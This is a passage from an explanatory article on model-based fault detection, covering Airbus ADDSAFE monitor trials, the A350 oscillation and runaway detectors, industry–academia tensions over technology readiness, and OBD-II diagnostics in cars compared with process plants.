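| Running time, as a share of the time allowed | 21% | 459% |

The two monitors detected faults equally reliably, but the aileron monitor would have needed a computer almost five times as fast. Vanek and colleagues expect later flight computers to be fast enough. But computing time is not always an obstacle. The Deimos design also detected aileron faults from the motion of the whole aircraft, and Airbus chose it for the benches.

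Faster hardware helps less with tuning. The ADDSAFE designs had between six and more than 40 parameters, many without a clear physical meaning. The elevator monitor started with three parameters, but its threshold had to rise with the commanded deflection because the model was less accurate at large angles. The aileron monitor's threshold had to rise with the roll rate. Choosing these thresholds took engineering insight and trial and error.

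This work has to be repeated for other aircraft, as Deckert warned after the F-8 flights. Manufacturers also have to repeat it for other surfaces, often with staff who did not design the method. Zolghadri argues that a crude method engineers know well may work better than a sophisticated one they cannot tune.

### What each side wanted from the other

Airbus hosted a workshop for 55 researchers, engineers and officials at the end of ADDSAFE. Marcos (2013) summarizes the positions of industry and academia in *Report on EU/IEEE-CSS Workshop on Industrial and Academic Experience*.

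The manufacturers wanted to protect their years of investment in aircraft models. They insisted that a method that ignores certification would never be used on an aircraft. They asked for step-by-step design procedures and tuning rules based on physical quantities. Advanced mathematics applied to very simplified problems did not reassure them.

The academics replied that they could not show a method's limits without detailed models. They did not think it was their job to become certification experts, and they asked for a few clear requirements instead of the full regulations. Marcos criticizes companies for often protecting their models too much, and academics for regarding modeling as a minor contribution and expecting the company to fix any problem with the model.

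Academic careers also give researchers little incentive to make their methods ready for industry. Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on a scale from 1, a basic principle, to 9, successful use in service. According to Zolghadri, university research usually ends by level 3 and industry takes over at level 6. The work in between consists of testing a method under realistic conditions, and more research on new filters would not replace it. This testing is slow and risky and produces few papers, and companies may also restrict what researchers can publish.

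### Savings in structural weight

Airbus adopted the A350 monitor because detecting smaller oscillations saves money. It allowed a lighter structure, so the aircraft burns less fuel on every flight.

The method also required few changes to the existing system, because Airbus and the University of Bordeaux improved only the residual. Goupil and colleagues recommend starting with small improvements like this. European regulators certified the A350 in September 2014, and it made its first commercial flight in January 2015 (Zolghadri, 2019, *Model-Based Fault Management for Aerospace Systems*).

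A runaway detector from the same partnership shows that technical success is not enough for industry to adopt a method. It works like the jamming monitor that tracks how a control surface responds to commands. Zolghadri reports that it detected every runaway in time and gave no false alarms on recorded A350 and A380 flights with simulated faults. It used about 0.1% of the flight computer's capacity. Its underlying theory dates from 1996, but the method had reached only level 5 by 2017. The simple check on the valve current was still good enough for existing aircraft. Zolghadri expects future aircraft to need earlier detection, since manufacturers want lower structural loads as they use more composite materials.

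### Cars and process plants

The law required carmakers to diagnose faults. New cars in the United States have needed a standardized onboard diagnosis system, called OBD-II, since the 1996 model year, and the European Union introduced similar rules for gasoline cars in the early 2000s. The system must turn on a dashboard light when a fault could raise emissions above a set limit, which for many parts is 1.5 times the emission standard.

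The law prescribes what a carmaker must detect but largely lets the carmaker choose the method. Residuals are a cheap way to comply because they use sensors the engine already has. Production cars make the comparison described at the beginning, between a stored air-flow table and an air-flow sensor. Engine computers also detect misfires from brief drops in the crankshaft's speed.

Car monitors also face easier conditions than aircraft monitors. Many run only in conditions such as steady driving with a warm engine, so engineers can avoid conditions where the model is poor. The warning light usually comes on only after the monitor has detected the same fault on two consecutive drives, and this persistence rule makes false alarms from noise much rarer. An aircraft monitor has to confirm a fault such as a runaway elevator during the same flight. A false alarm in a car normally leads to a workshop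 visit, while on an aircraft it can disable a healthy actuator or delay a flight.

Production volume matters too. If an engine model costs $1 million to build and tune and is used in 500,000 cars, it costs $2 per car. A chemical plant may be the only one of its kind, so its owner pays the full amount for a single plant, and pays again to update the model when the catalyst ages or the product changes.

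For both aircraft oscillations and car emissions, someone had specified how large a fault matters, and missing a fault that large had consequences. A controller certified for coefficients from 0.88 to 0.92 meets the first condition, because its proof defines the permitted error. Its owner may still see no reason to pay for a monitor unless a regulator requires one or the monitor allows smaller safety margins.

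### Whether adoption is undercounted

The apparent gap between theory and industrial use depends partly on what counts as adoption. Zolghadri counts only technology in commercial or mission service, which excludes simulations, test benches and even flight tests. That standard is reasonable for a product, but it leaves out methods that work but need a new aircraft program to enter service.

Outsiders may also overlook methods that companies already use. Airbus kept the required error rates for ADDSAFE confidential, and Vanek and colleagues had to publish their results without physical units. A company has little reason to describe a working monitor in a journal. Lopes and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, write that manufacturers have been adding analytical redundancy to air data systems for more than two decades, in response to faults that the voting logic handled incorrectly.

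Simple monitors are also easy to overlook because engineers may not call them model-based. The runaway check compares a measured current with one computed from the command and the position, so ε is a residual, even though the model is a single gain. Zolghadri classifies this check as conventional practice. If such checks count, residuals are common on aircraft and in cars.

This reply does not apply to the more advanced theory. Zolghadri, who worked with Airbus for about a decade and knew some of its unpublished methods, still described the algorithms in flight-critical systems as "relatively simple". Industry adopted the practice of comparing a machine with a model, usually a small one that covers a single component, but made much less use of the methods for designing the best possible residual.
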